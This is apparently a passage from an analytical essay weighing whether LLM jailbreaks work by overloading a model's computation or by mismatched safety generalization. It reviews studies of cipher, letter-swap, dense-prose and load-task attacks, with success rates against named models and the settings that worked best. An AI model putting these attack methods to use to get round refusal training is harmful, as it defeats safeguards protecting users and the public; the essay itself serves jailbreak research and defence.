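The capacity that runs out could be the model's budget of reasoning tokens, which is fixed when a developer or user limits the length of its chain of thought. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and a load task takes 950, only 50 remain for considering the request. But this can't explain a jailbreak of a model that answers immediately, and a model that reasons may consider safety in its first few sentences, before it starts on the load task.

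The claim that a model is overloaded predicts very little until it specifies which resource has run out. More reasoning helps if the limit is the token budget or the number of serial steps, but it could hurt if the limit is attention, because each new token competes with the request for attention. Researchers who study "refusal dilution" claim that long chains of thought cause this second kind of problem.

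### Why success rises and then falls

Encodings and load tasks often work best at a moderate level of difficulty. It is tempting to treat this pattern as evidence of overload, but a simple model shows why it isn't. An attack succeeds when the model can give a competent answer and doesn't refuse:

success = P(competent answer) × (1 − P(refusal given a competent reading))

The first factor is the chance that the model understands the prompt and could give a useful answer if it were willing. The probability of refusal applies only to cases in which it has understood. Here are three invented prompts:

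| Form of the request | P(competent answer) | P(refusal given a competent reading) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Moderately altered | 0.8 | 0.3 | 56% |
| Heavily altered | 0.1 | 0.05 | 9.5% |

The plain request fails because the model refuses it, and the heavily altered one fails mostly because the model can't understand it. With moderate alteration, the model understands most requests and refuses less than a third of those it understands.

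Mismatched generalization and capacity exhaustion both explain these numbers, so the numbers alone don't favour either one. Under mismatched generalization, a moderately altered request lies outside safety training but within what the model learned in pretraining, and a heavily altered one lies outside both. Under capacity exhaustion, a moderate load leaves the model enough computation to answer the request but not to judge whether it is safe, and a heavy load leaves too little for either.

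The curve gives some information about how quickly refusal weakens. Suppose difficulty reduced the probabilities of refusal and competence in the same proportion. If a fraction *x* of each remained, the success rate would be *x*(1 − 0.98*x*), which still rises and then falls but never exceeds about 26%. A success rate of 56% on single attempts would therefore mean that refusal had fallen proportionally more than competence.

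Mismatched generalization predicts this difference because, under that explanation, refusal generalizes to fewer prompts than understanding does. Capacity exhaustion predicts it only if the safety judgement is also more fragile than the rest of the task. That additional hypothesis needs its own evidence, though it could be true, because a model usually decides whether to refuse in the first few tokens of its response but can spread the work of answering over hundreds.

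The model also helps explain why some jailbreaks make responses safer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares how often the same systems respond unsafely to plain requests and to jailbreak versions of them. The share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points overall, but it fell for three of the five large systems. Possible reasons are that the system couldn't decode or follow the prompt, that it recognised the jailbreak, or that the judge couldn't understand a disguised response. The benchmark also describes a capability threshold for attacks that require decoding. A system below this threshold responds harmlessly because it hasn't understood the request. Once a system is capable enough to decode the request, the attack succeeds unless safety training covers the altered form.

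A jailbreak prompt can have a low success rate because the model refuses or because it can't answer questions in that form. To tell these apart, researchers need to count refusals separately and test whether the model can answer harmless questions in the same form. Separate counts still would not show whether capacity exhaustion or mismatched generalization explains the jailbreak, because both imply that refusal weakens before competence does.

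### Varying load and familiarity separately

Most jailbreak experiments make the prompt stranger and more demanding at the same time. A crossed design would vary the two independently by testing both familiar and unfamiliar forms at each level of demand.

Researchers could do this by teaching an open model two invented codes of the same type, using only harmless text, until it answers questions equally well in both. They would choose one code at random and add harmful requests with refusals in that code to the safety training. They would then test the model on new harmful requests in both codes, each preceded by a short or long harmless exercise. The codes would take about the same effort to decode, but safety training would cover only one of them, and the long exercise would require more work than the short one.

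The safety examples would have to include both short and long exercises. Otherwise the long exercise would be less familiar as well as more demanding. The short exercise would also need filler text that the model can ignore, so that the prompts are equally long. Without the filler, the dilution of attention in a longer prompt could be mistaken for an effect of effort.

The table shows refusal rates that each explanation might lead us to expect. The figures are invented, and only the pattern matters.

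| Test prompt | Mismatched generalization alone | Capacity exhaustion alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered code, short exercise | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Covered code, long exercise | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| Uncovered code, short exercise | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| Uncovered code, long exercise | 50% | 50% | 20% |

In the last column, the long exercise lowers refusal by 15 points with the covered code and by 50 points with the uncovered one. A difference like this would suggest that load reduces refusal mainly when the model has had little training in refusing requests in that form.

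Adapala's experiment is a partial precedent, though it tested ordinary reasoning, not jailbreaks. Adapala kept the questions equally difficult and varied the amount of irrelevant material around them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% correctly without this material and did worse as more was added. Two small open models scored 0% even without it, so the test could not show whether load affected them. A jailbreak experiment could fail in the same way if the model almost never refused under the lightest load, or if it could not read the codes.

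### What each explanation predicts

The crossed design covers the first two rows of the table below. The other rows describe more evidence that could distinguish the explanations, assuming only one is true.

| What researchers change or measure | Mismatched generalization predicts | Capacity exhaustion predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More load, equally familiar form | Refusal stays about the same | Refusal falls as load increases |
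| Less familiar form, equal load | Refusal falls | Refusal stays about the same |
| Harm to other abilities | None is necessary; the model may answer harmless questions in that form as well as ever | Other demanding judgements get worse too, unless refusal is unusually fragile |
| Extra computation, such as reasoning before the answer | Little improvement, unless the reasoning restates the request in a familiar form | Refusal recovers, if the extra computation supplies what was short |
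| Larger models with the same safety training | More forms become readable, so more attacks work | A given load does less damage, and attacks need heavier loads |
| Internal signs of harmfulness | They may be present or missing in a given form, but do not fade as load increases | They weaken or appear later as load increases |
| Retraining on the failing prompts at constant load | Refusal returns | Refusal returns only if the model learns a cheaper judgement or gives up accuracy elsewhere |

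Some of these tests are weak because they can change more than one thing at once. Reasoning gives a model more time, but the model will often also decode the request into plain English, which makes it more familiar. Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in their safety training as well as their size. An attacker can also use a harder code against a more capable model, as Huang and colleagues did.

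If a model learns through retraining to refuse under heavy load, a supporter of capacity exhaustion can say that practice reduced the computation the judgement needs. Researchers should decide in advance what else to measure, so that this reply can't fit every result. If computation was scarce and the judgement still needs as much of it, the model should do worse elsewhere when it recovers its refusals, such as by making more mistakes in the load task. Researchers could also increase the load further after retraining. If refusal depends on a limited resource, it should eventually fail again. Mismatched generalization gives no reason for it to fail while the form stays familiar and the model can still understand the request.

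### How both could be true

The two explanations might apply to different jailbreaks. Overload is unlikely to explain why past-tense requests work, but it could contribute when a plainly worded request follows a demanding exercise.

Both explanations could also be true of the same jailbreak, because practice can change how much computation a judgement takes. Suppose the earlier model with 32 layers, which has to recognise harm by layer 24, needs 10 layers to decode a Base64 request. Because it has seen few harmful requests in Base64, it needs another 16 layers to recognise the harm, which it does at layer 26, too late to refuse. Safety training on Base64 might reduce those 16 layers to 10, so that the model recognises the harm at layer 20. An easier code that took 6 layers to decode would also solve the problem without new training, because the model would then recognise the harm at layer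 22.

In this example the jailbreak works because the model lacks both practice and computation, and more of either would prevent it. Even after the additional training, a code that took 16 layers to decode would again delay the judgement until layer 26. Developers would then have to reduce the number of layers the judgement takes even further, or let the model write out the decoded request before it decides.

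## Are requests that are harder to decode refused less often?

Encodings seem to be a good way to test capacity exhaustion, because researchers can make a code harder in small steps and measure how often a model refuses at each step. If decoding uses up the computation needed to judge whether a request is safe, the model should refuse less often as the code gets harder. Huang and colleagues designed their attack, bijection learning, around codes of adjustable difficulty, and they present their results as evidence of computational overload.

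### The bijection learning experiment

In this attack, a bijection (a one-to-one mapping) turns letters of the alphabet into other letters, numbers or longer strings. The researchers generate each code at random, so the model can't have memorised it in pretraining. The prompt teaches the code with ten translated passages of ordinary text and ends with the encoded request. The model answers in the same code, and the researchers decode the answer.

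Two settings control the code's difficulty. Dispersion is the number of letters the code changes, from 0 (plain English) to 26 (every letter). Encoding length is the number of characters that replace each changed letter, and longer replacements are harder to learn.

Huang and colleagues attacked five models from 2024 with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They tried up to 20 random codes per request on the Claude models and 36 or 40 on the GPT models, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. A model judge screened the answers, and people then removed its false positives.

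| Model | One attempt | Many attempts, model judge | Many attempts, after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30.8% | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7% | 87.2% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.9% | 82.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.7% | 75.0% | 59.1% |

Much of the final success rate comes from repeated attempts. A single attempt on GPT-4o worked for about one request in ten. Human review lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but only 3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

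The researchers tested the effect of difficulty in a smaller experiment on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, with 35 requests and six attempts at each. They sorted the failures into stock refusals, incoherent text, and short replies that repeated the request without helping. When the code changed few letters, the models often refused. As it changed more letters, refusals fell to zero. The attack's success rate rose at first, then also fell to zero as more replies became incoherent or unhelpful.

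For these two models, harder codes did bring fewer refusals. But the absence of refusals at the highest dispersion is weak evidence that refusal weakened, because a model that can't decode a request can't detect anything in it to refuse. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they could have missed a refusal that the model garbled while encoding it. The early rise in success is stronger evidence, because it could only happen if refusal weakened while the models could still understand and answer.

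A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee useful answers. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) compared refusal rates with scores for the quality of harmful answers, and found that attacks using ciphers or rare languages often scored much lower for quality than their refusal rates would suggest.

Huang and colleagues then tested how the codes affected other abilities by giving the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, in codes of varying difficulty, with ten solved questions in the same code as examples. Scores fell steadily as dispersion and encoding length increased. When every letter was replaced by a four- or five-digit number, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet could no longer answer.

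Huang and colleagues plotted attack success against MMLU score and found that success peaked at an intermediate score for the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families. Within a family, the more capable model had a higher peak, which came at a higher MMLU score. They take this as support for their overload hypothesis.

### Does overload follow from these results?

Every change that makes the code harder also makes the text less familiar. A request with two altered letters still looks much like the English requests in safety training, but a request written in two-digit numbers doesn't. Mismatched generalization therefore also predicts fewer refusals as the code gets harder, even if the model isn't short of computation.

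The attack by Huang and colleagues, which uses examples to teach the model a random code, fits the original definition of mismatched generalization well enough. Wei and colleagues defined it in terms of prompts to which pretraining and instruction following generalize but safety training doesn't. Models learn in pretraining to pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, and the attack relies on that ability. Huang and colleagues argue that their attack departs from mismatched generalization, but they describe it more narrowly, as involving inputs that resemble pretraining data but not safety data, and a random code resembles neither.

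A simpler explanation for the falling MMLU scores could also be that the model misreads some of the questions. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly when it reads them properly and guesses among the four options when it misreads them. If the code makes it misread 30% of the questions, its score falls to 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 25% = 67%, even though it reasons as well as before about the questions it can read. In an audit of newer Claude models, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that accuracy under ciphers closely tracked decoding success. To show overload, the researchers would have had to check which questions the model decoded correctly and find that it did worse on those too.

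Overload isn't needed to explain why the peak moves with capability, either. In the following invented example, two models refuse equally often once they understand a request and differ only in how well they read the codes.

| | Easier code | Harder code |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals among understood requests, both models | 60% | 20% |
| Requests the weaker model understands | 70% | 20% |
| Success against the weaker model | 28% | 16% |
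| Requests the stronger model understands | 95% | 80% |
| Success against the stronger model | 38% | 64% |

The stronger model's peak is higher and comes at a harder code, yet the model still understands more at that peak than the weaker model does at its own. If overload is the cause, a given code should take up a smaller share of the stronger model's capacity, so that model should refuse more of the requests it understands in that code. Testing this could help distinguish the explanations, but Huang and colleagues plotted refusal rates only for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which come from different developers and surely had different safety training.

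The link between capability and vulnerability was also weaker in the main experiment than in the plot. GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini, and Claude 3 Opus was less vulnerable than Claude 3 Haiku.

The Gemini models didn't follow this pattern. Their success rates kept rising as the codes got easier. If the effort of decoding prevents refusal, refusals should increase as the codes get easier, but here they didn't increase enough to lower the success rate. Mismatched generalization doesn't obviously predict this result either, since the easier codes are closer to plain English. Perhaps these models already refused few prompts of this kind, which contain tens of thousands of tokens of translation exercises, so easier codes mainly improved their answers.

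A separate checker as capable as the target model lowered the jailbreak success rate by only ten percentage points, even though the checker did not have to write an answer and so should have had computation to spare.

### Stacked ciphers and reasoning models

A fall in refusals is easier to interpret if researchers also measure whether the model can decode the request. In *Three Minds, One Legend*, Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with models that reason before they answer. They layered up to six ciphers on a request and told the model how to undo them. They reported both the attack success rate and a recovery rate, the share of prompts from which the model could reconstruct the original request.

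They first tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 1,583 requests, using single ciphers. The last column below is the success rate divided by the recovery rate, assuming the model could answer only requests it had recovered.

| Cipher | Recovery rate | Attack success rate | Success among recovered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented for the study | 99.6% | 27.5% | 28% |
| Caesar (shifts every letter by the same amount) | 99.6% | 27.2% | 27% |
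| Each word reversed | 99.4% | 25.0% | 25% |
| ASCII character codes | 100% | 18.8% | 19% |
| Hexadecimal character codes | 100% | 15.8% | 16% |
| Vigenère (the shift varies along the text) | 44.9% | 15.2% | 34% |

Vigenère was by far the hardest to decode. It had the lowest success rate overall but the highest among recovered requests, as we would expect if the model refuses less often when requests are harder to decode. The other rows don't follow this pattern, since success ranged from 16% to 27% even though the model recovered almost every request. Familiarity doesn't explain the order much better, because the Caesar cipher is one of the best known and worked about as often as the invented one. Recovery rates are also a limited measure of load, since they show whether the model can decode a request but not how much computation that takes.

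*MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared a larger set of 21 ciphers on 12 models, encoding only the harmful words. The researchers suggest that models recognise and refuse requests in simple ciphers but misread those in complicated ones. However, they had no independent measure of complexity, and different ciphers tended to work on different requests. A single scale of difficulty could explain this only if each request had its own range of difficulty in which the model could decode it but wouldn't refuse.

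Nguyen and colleagues' results with stacked ciphers are more informative. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 125 requests in two layouts. The original layout mixed the encoded text into the rest of the prompt, and the other set it apart.

| Number of ciphers | Recovery, original layout | Success, original layout | Recovery, text set apart | Success, text set apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.6% | 99.2% | 19.8% |
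| 2 | 99.4% | 53.6% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 65.6% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

In the original layout, a second cipher raised success from 1.6% to 53.6% and left recovery almost unchanged. The model could decode the requests about as well as before but was far more willing to answer them, so misreading can't explain the increase.

Capacity exhaustion explains this easily, because a second cipher adds decoding work. Mismatched generalization explains it less easily than it explains bijection learning. If the model writes out the decoded request in its chain of thought, it produces the same English sentence after one cipher or two, and safety training covers English sentences. A supporter of mismatched generalization could reply that the sentence now follows a long decoding exercise, in a prompt that asks the model to restore part of a story, and that safety training contains few refusals in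 that context.

The layout test counts against capacity exhaustion. Nguyen and colleagues set the text apart to reduce the "cognitive load" of decoding. If load weakens refusal, the attacks should have succeeded less often, but they succeeded more often with one, two and three ciphers. They conclude that the best attack is complex enough to get past the safety mechanisms and clear enough to produce a full answer. But the model already recovered 98% of single-cipher requests in the original layout, so extra clarity could hardly explain an 18-point rise in success. The new layout may have worked better because it was less familiar. It's also unclear whether it reduced the load, since the model recovered fewer requests with two ciphers. The success rates for the new layout don't match whole numbers of requests out of 125, so the two layouts may not have been tested on the same set.

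The choice of requests also exaggerates the effect of the second cipher. Of the original 1,583 requests, 1,287 had succeeded at least once with a single cipher. Nguyen and colleagues drew their 125 from the other 296, which o4-mini had refused in every cipher. The success rate with one cipher was therefore bound to be low for o4-mini, and probably for other models that refuse similar requests. With a random sample, that rate would have been higher, leaving less room for the second cipher to raise it.

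When Nguyen and colleagues chose the ciphers at random, the attack's success rate generally fell from the fourth cipher onwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could decode only about half the requests that used six. Their adaptive version, which used earlier failures to choose the next ciphers, showed no such fall, and its success rate eventually reached 80.8% with o4-mini and 85.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, they counted a request as a success once the attack had worked with any number of ciphers, so this rate could not fall as they added more.

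### Swapped letters in newer models

In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) combines the two explanations in one hypothesis and reports an experiment on newer models. Rivasseau taught the models codes that swap pairs of letters. More swaps, up to 13, make a harder code. Rivasseau switched off the models' reasoning because, with it on, they translated the request into English and the code no longer got past their safety training.

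| Model | Swapped pairs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 or more | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 10 or more | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3, chosen to disguise one word | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1 of 5 |

Five samples give only a rough estimate of the true rates. An attack that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

Rivasseau hypothesizes that when a model has to communicate in an unfamiliar way, there is often a threshold of difficulty beyond which it abandons its safety training but stays helpful. Developers train models to be helpful first and to refuse some requests later, which might make helpfulness more robust. Upadhayay and colleagues had already combined the explanations in a similar way. Rivasseau argues that an unfamiliar form isn't enough to cause a jailbreak, because models still refuse when the code has only a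 few swaps. Difficulty matters too, but the hypothesis doesn't specify what runs out at the threshold.

Some of the results suggest that refusal depended on whether the model recognised a particular word. With Rivasseau's standard list of letter swaps, the most incriminating word in the test request becomes well disguised at about the seventh swap, and Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time with seven swaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied after only three swaps when Rivasseau chose them to disguise that word, although its answers contained little detail and often broke off. Three swaps leave 20 of the 26 letters unchanged, so the code should be relatively easy, and whether the word is recognisable seems to matter more here than total difficulty. If so, safety training failed to generalize to the disguised word. The disguised word can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 3 Flash needed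 ten swaps from the standard list before it complied every time.

Rivasseau also reports, as an impression and without giving counts, that answers in easier codes usually came with a safety warning, but that in harder codes the warning often disappeared and the answers became longer and more detailed. This fits better with a loss of caution alone than with a general shortage of computation, which should have made the answers worse.

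GPT-5.5, by contrast, usually refused in the code itself, at greater length than it normally would, and offered related help such as historical background. When the code got harder still, it produced gibberish. There was little or no range of difficulty in which it had stopped refusing but could still use the code well. This rules out a universal threshold, so any threshold must depend on how a model was trained. Rivasseau did get harmful answers from GPT-5.5 every time by adding another known jailbreak, but that makes the cause harder to identify.

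Smaller or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, tended to agree to the requests and then produce vague or meaningless text. These responses score zero in a count of successful attacks, even though the models didn't refuse.

The attack requires the model's reasoning to be turned off. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, returns an error if a user tries to turn its reasoning off, and Rivasseau thinks it is unlikely to be vulnerable to this version of the attack.

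### Dense wording without a code

Text can be hard to process even when it isn't encoded. In *InfoFlood* (Yadav, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites a short harmful request as at least 180 words of dense academic prose and revises it whenever the attack fails. On one standard set of requests, the success rate ranged from 75% against Gemini 2.0 Flash to 96% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models have since replaced all three.

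Yadav and colleagues call the cause "information overload" and argue that complicated language disrupts the model's comprehension. But they counted an attack as successful only when the judge gave the answer the highest possible score, which was reserved for comprehensive harmful answers. A model can't write such an answer without understanding the request, so any failure was in recognizing that the request was harmful.

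They compared Llama 3.1 8B's final-layer activations for 50 safe requests, 50 plainly worded malicious requests and 50 rewritten malicious requests. The activations for rewritten requests were much closer to those for safe requests than to those for plainly worded malicious ones. The average cosine distance, where 0 means that two sets of activations point in the same direction, was 0.20 between rewritten and safe requests, 0.56 between rewritten and plainly worded malicious requests, and 0.59 between safe and plainly worded malicious requests.

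Yadav and colleagues take this as support for overload, but mismatched generalization would also predict it. If safety training taught the model to refuse requests with certain internal features, and the rewriting removes those features, the model won't refuse. Capacity exhaustion could produce the same distances if dense text left the model unable to compute that the request was harmful. To show that, the researchers would have had to increase the density gradually while keeping the content the same, and find that signs of harm faded.

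The distances could also reflect style rather than safety, because activations carry information about length, vocabulary and tone as well as harm. One way to test this would be to rewrite harmless requests in the same dense prose and measure their distances too. Another would be to check whether the rewritten attacks that failed were further from the safe requests than the attacks that succeeded.

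Besides changing the text's density, the rewriting can put the request in the past tense, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion found effective on its own, and it adds invented scholarly references and assurances about ethics. Those additions give the model reasons to comply, so competing objectives may contribute too.

Jailbreaks succeeded most often with prompts of about 190 to 270 words and less often with longer ones. This is another rise and fall that might suggest overload. But the revision step can lengthen a prompt after a failed attempt, so the longest prompts may contain the requests that models were most reluctant to answer.

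One defence they tested, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some of the characters in each, and compares the responses. It lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 86% to 56%, with similar reductions for the other three models. This is a small hint that effort isn't the main cause, because altered text should take more effort to read, and we might then have expected the attack to work better. However, the alterations could also have garbled the request, or the comparison between copies could have lowered the success rate.

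### Difficulty and unfamiliarity rise together

Load is hard to separate from unfamiliarity in these experiments, partly because familiar text tends to be easier to decode. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models on several kinds of encrypted text and found that they generally decoded well-known, structured text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than unpatterned private data. A cipher's rules are the same for any text, but the models seem to have avoided some of the work of applying them by using their knowledge of English to guess likely words. The load therefore depends on the model's training as well as on the cipher.

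Even dispersion, the most carefully controlled measure in these studies, combines how hard a request is to read with how much it differs from ordinary English. It counts how many letters of the alphabet a code changes, but some letters are far more common than others. The eight most common letters make up about 64% of ordinary English text and the eight rarest about 6%. Two codes with a dispersion of 8 could therefore change most of a request or almost none of it, and the one that changes more makes the request both harder to read and less like ordinary English. This may help explain why Huang and colleagues found individual codes that worked much better than average. Against GPT-4o-mini, one selected code succeeded on 26.3% of requests in a single attempt, compared with 13.9% for an average code.

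Degraded images raise the same problem as ciphers. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* attributes the images' success to the effort of transcribing them, but a blurred image is also less like the clear ones probably used in safety training.

Encoding harmful requests can show that a model understands some requests it fails to refuse. The jump in attack success from one cipher to two is good evidence of this because the recovery rate stayed so high, even allowing for how the requests were selected. A rise and fall in success as difficulty increases can't show why refusals fail before understanding does, since each step changes both the amount of decoding work and the form of the request.

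The crossed design described earlier, which uses two codes that a model reads equally well, would separate the two explanations. A test that takes less work would be to fine-tune the model on harmless text in one code, with no refusals in the text. If the model then refuses more of the harmful requests it understands in that code, the effort of decoding was probably part of the problem. Fine-tuning on harmless text can itself weaken refusal, so a second copy of the model would need the same amount of fine-tuning in a different code as a control.

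It's simpler for researchers to leave the request in plain English, which safety training certainly covers, and put the extra work elsewhere in the prompt.

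## Does added work weaken refusal alone or the whole model?

If a load task takes up computation that the model needs for everything it does, the model's ordinary answers should get worse when its refusals fail. If only refusals get worse, either the safety judgement is unusually fragile or the model was never short of computation. Dong and colleagues tested this in 2024 by putting the same load tasks before harmful and harmless instructions. They left both kinds of instruction in plain English, so the difficulty of decoding a request can't explain their results.

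### The lookup experiment

The prompt contained a randomly generated table that matched short strings of characters to single characters, and one or more coded strings, called queries. The model had to translate the queries before carrying out the instruction. The researchers could enlarge the exercise by adding table entries or queries, or by making each query longer.

Dong and colleagues tested load tasks on four small open models of the time, using two standard sets of harmful requests. They scored the answers with both a keyword list and a larger model, Llama3-70B. On the JailbreakBench requests, the success rate against Vicuna-7B rose from 13% to 96% by the keyword judge and from 8% to 78% by the model judge. For Llama3-8B, the rate was 77% by the keyword judge and 64% by the model judge. Mistral-7B answered every request in the other set, AdvBench, but by the model judge it had already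 answered 58% of them without a load task. Dong and colleagues describe repeating the procedure until an attempt succeeds, so these rates may include several tries per request.

The attack success rate on Llama2-7B rose only from 0% to 6% on JailbreakBench by the keyword judge and stayed at 0% on AdvBench. Vicuna-7B has about as many parameters, so an exercise that exhausts a model of that size should have exhausted Llama2-7B too. A supporter of capacity exhaustion could answer that Llama 2's training had made its safety judgement require less computation, but then the safety training mattered more than the size of the load.

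Dong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and found that attacks on larger models needed more load. Two queries were enough for a 100% success rate against the 3-billion model, while the attack on the 32-billion model worked best with four. Capacity exhaustion predicts this pattern, but mismatched generalization could also explain it. Larger models may extend their refusal training to a wider range of prompts, and a four-query prompt may still fall outside that range because it is more unusual than a two-query one.

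### Which part of the exercise matters?

Dong and colleagues recorded both how accurately the models did the lookups and how often the attack succeeded. The last column of the table follows from the design of the exercise.

| Change to the exercise | Accuracy on the lookups | Attack success | Text the model writes before its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More queries | Falls sharply | Rises | More |
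| Longer queries | Rises | Similar success with a smaller table (less clear for Qwen2.5-7B) | More |
| More table entries | Changes little | Fluctuates without a steady rise | About the same |

Adding queries made the lookups less accurate and the attack more successful, which is the best evidence for overload. Adding entries to the table also makes the prompt longer and odder, but it had no consistent effect on the attack's success, so prompt length can't be the whole explanation.

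The results for longer queries don't fit so well. The models did lookups with longer queries more accurately, which suggests less strain, yet the attack worked with a smaller table. Accuracy may be a poor measure of strain here, because a longer query still takes more work in total, and Dong and colleagues suggest that its extra context helps the model.

The amount of text the model writes before its answer could explain all three changes. When the queries are many or long, the model writes a lot of cooperative text before it reaches the harmful request. That text may make a refusal less likely, as a dictated opening does, so competing objectives may account for some of the lookup attack's success.

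### Is the safety judgement more fragile?

Llama3-8B, the only model in this test, followed harmless instructions about as well under load as without it, and did somewhat better with larger tables and more queries. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that safety mechanisms may be more sensitive to a shortage of computation than ordinary answering.

That could be true, but the test was too easy to show it. The judge checked only whether a response addressed the instruction, so it would have missed answers that became shallower or less accurate. A stricter test would use questions that are already hard for the model and have known answers, such as multi-step maths problems. If accuracy on these fell under the same load, the shortage would affect the whole model. If accuracy held up while refusals failed, the safety judgement would have to be more fragile than multi-step arithmetic, which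 is a much stronger claim.

The improvement under load is also hard to explain by a shortage of capacity. Dong and colleagues suggest that a challenging exercise may improve the model's performance on the next task. Another possibility is that Llama3-8B refused some harmless instructions when they came alone but not under load. Counting refusals and poor answers separately would distinguish the two explanations.

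The experiment most needs a control task that is just as unfamiliar but easy. Researchers could keep the table and the queries but print the correct translation beside each query, so that the model only had to copy it. The prompt would look much the same, and the model would write the same text before its answer. If the success rate against Llama3-8B stayed near 64%, the effort of looking things up would not be the cause. If it fell towards 1%, the effort would matter, and the odd format and cooperative start would not be enough to explain the jailbreak.

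### Stacked exercises

Upadhayay and colleagues, unlike Dong and colleagues, found that ordinary answers got worse under load. They took 100 questions from a standard test of chat assistants, disguised them with extra markup and put a growing number of exercises, such as writing out numbers in words, before each question. Three model judges compared the answers at each level of load with answers given without any load. Scores fell significantly from one level to the next (p = 0.005).

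In another test, the models wrote code to draw an owl or a unicorn, and the drawings got much worse as the load grew. Two Gemini models stopped producing usable code when the researchers disguised the request, before they added any exercises. So trouble reading the question can reduce performance by itself. Comparing two answers also detects smaller declines than checking whether one answer addresses the instruction, so the results don't necessarily contradict those of Dong and colleagues.

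For the attack, Upadhayay and colleagues replaced the ordinary questions with harmful ones. They started at the lowest of six levels of load, tried several paraphrases of each question, and moved a question to the next level only if every paraphrase had failed. They then added up the successes across levels, so the total can only grow as the level rises, even if load has no effect.

Their counts allow a fairer comparison, the share of the remaining questions that succeeded at each level. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

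| Model and number of questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 232 | 92% | 68% | 17% | 20% | 100% | none left |
| GPT-4, 232 | 50% | 42% | 31% | 19% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 232 | 13% | 20% | 43% | 55% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4, 100 from JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% | 42% | 48% | 40% | 44% |

Claude 3 Opus answered 213 of the 232 questions at the lowest level, where the only exercise was the light task of writing out the question without its markup. Its percentages at later levels come from 19 questions or fewer. The attack always included at least one exercise, so the counts don't show how often the disguise would have worked alone.

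The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro fit capacity exhaustion better. The questions left at each level should be the ones the model is most reluctant to answer, yet the share it answered rose from 13% to 55% over four levels. GPT-4 answered none of the JailbreakBench questions at the first two levels and 42% at the third. But the levels differ in the kinds of exercise as well as the amount, so one particular exercise could be responsible. A steadily growing overload also doesn't explain why the success rate fell to zero at level five and recovered at level six.

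Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all six levels and was very good at detecting the hidden questions. Upadhayay and colleagues reached a 53% success rate against it only after they designed new exercises and a new disguise by trial and error. Since they changed both, the result doesn't show that Claude needed more load.

The researchers also tested Llama Guard 2, a separate model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and it failed to flag the attack prompts as harmful. Llama Guard 2 did not have to do the exercises, so the exercises could not have used up its computation, which is what the researchers propose happens in the main model. It probably could not recognise a harmful request disguised that way.

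Upadhayay and colleagues also appeal to mismatched generalization and competing objectives, and all three explanations could be true together. But their attack changes the amount of work, the form of the request and the instructions at once, so its success rate can't show how much each contributes.

### The jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax offers a more precise way to look for a general shortage. To measure it, researchers need questions that a model refuses but that have known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this problem by instructing or fine-tuning models to refuse harmless maths or biology questions, then jailbreaking them. They define the tax as

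(accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / accuracy of the original model.

They leave refusals out of the jailbroken accuracy, so an attack that rarely works can still have a tax of zero.

Llama 3.1 70B originally answered 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems correctly. An attack called PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers, cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Adding an instruction to answer the forbidden questions did not reduce accuracy. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with as many as 200 examples of answered questions, reduced it only slightly.

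If jailbreaks worked by creating a general shortage of computation, the more successful ones should usually reduce the model's performance more. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between the two. Attacks with similar success rates reduced performance by very different amounts, and some left nearly all of the model's original ability intact. A model can therefore stop refusing without becoming much worse at the task.

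The large losses don't have to come from a shortage of capacity either. When another model rewrites a prompt, it can drop information or surround the question with a distracting story. In one version of PAIR, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question, but this doesn't remove the distraction. None of the eight attacks they studied contained a load task, so their results can't rule out overload in the lookup experiment.

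The study includes a control for unfamiliar content. The researchers had GPT-4o reword maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drugs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of them. They also made a version about unicorns and magic potions, which is just as odd but harmless. Some jailbreaks got Haiku to answer more than 99% of the harmful versions, but its accuracy on them was as much as 26% lower than on the unicorn versions, so odd subject matter doesn't explain the loss.

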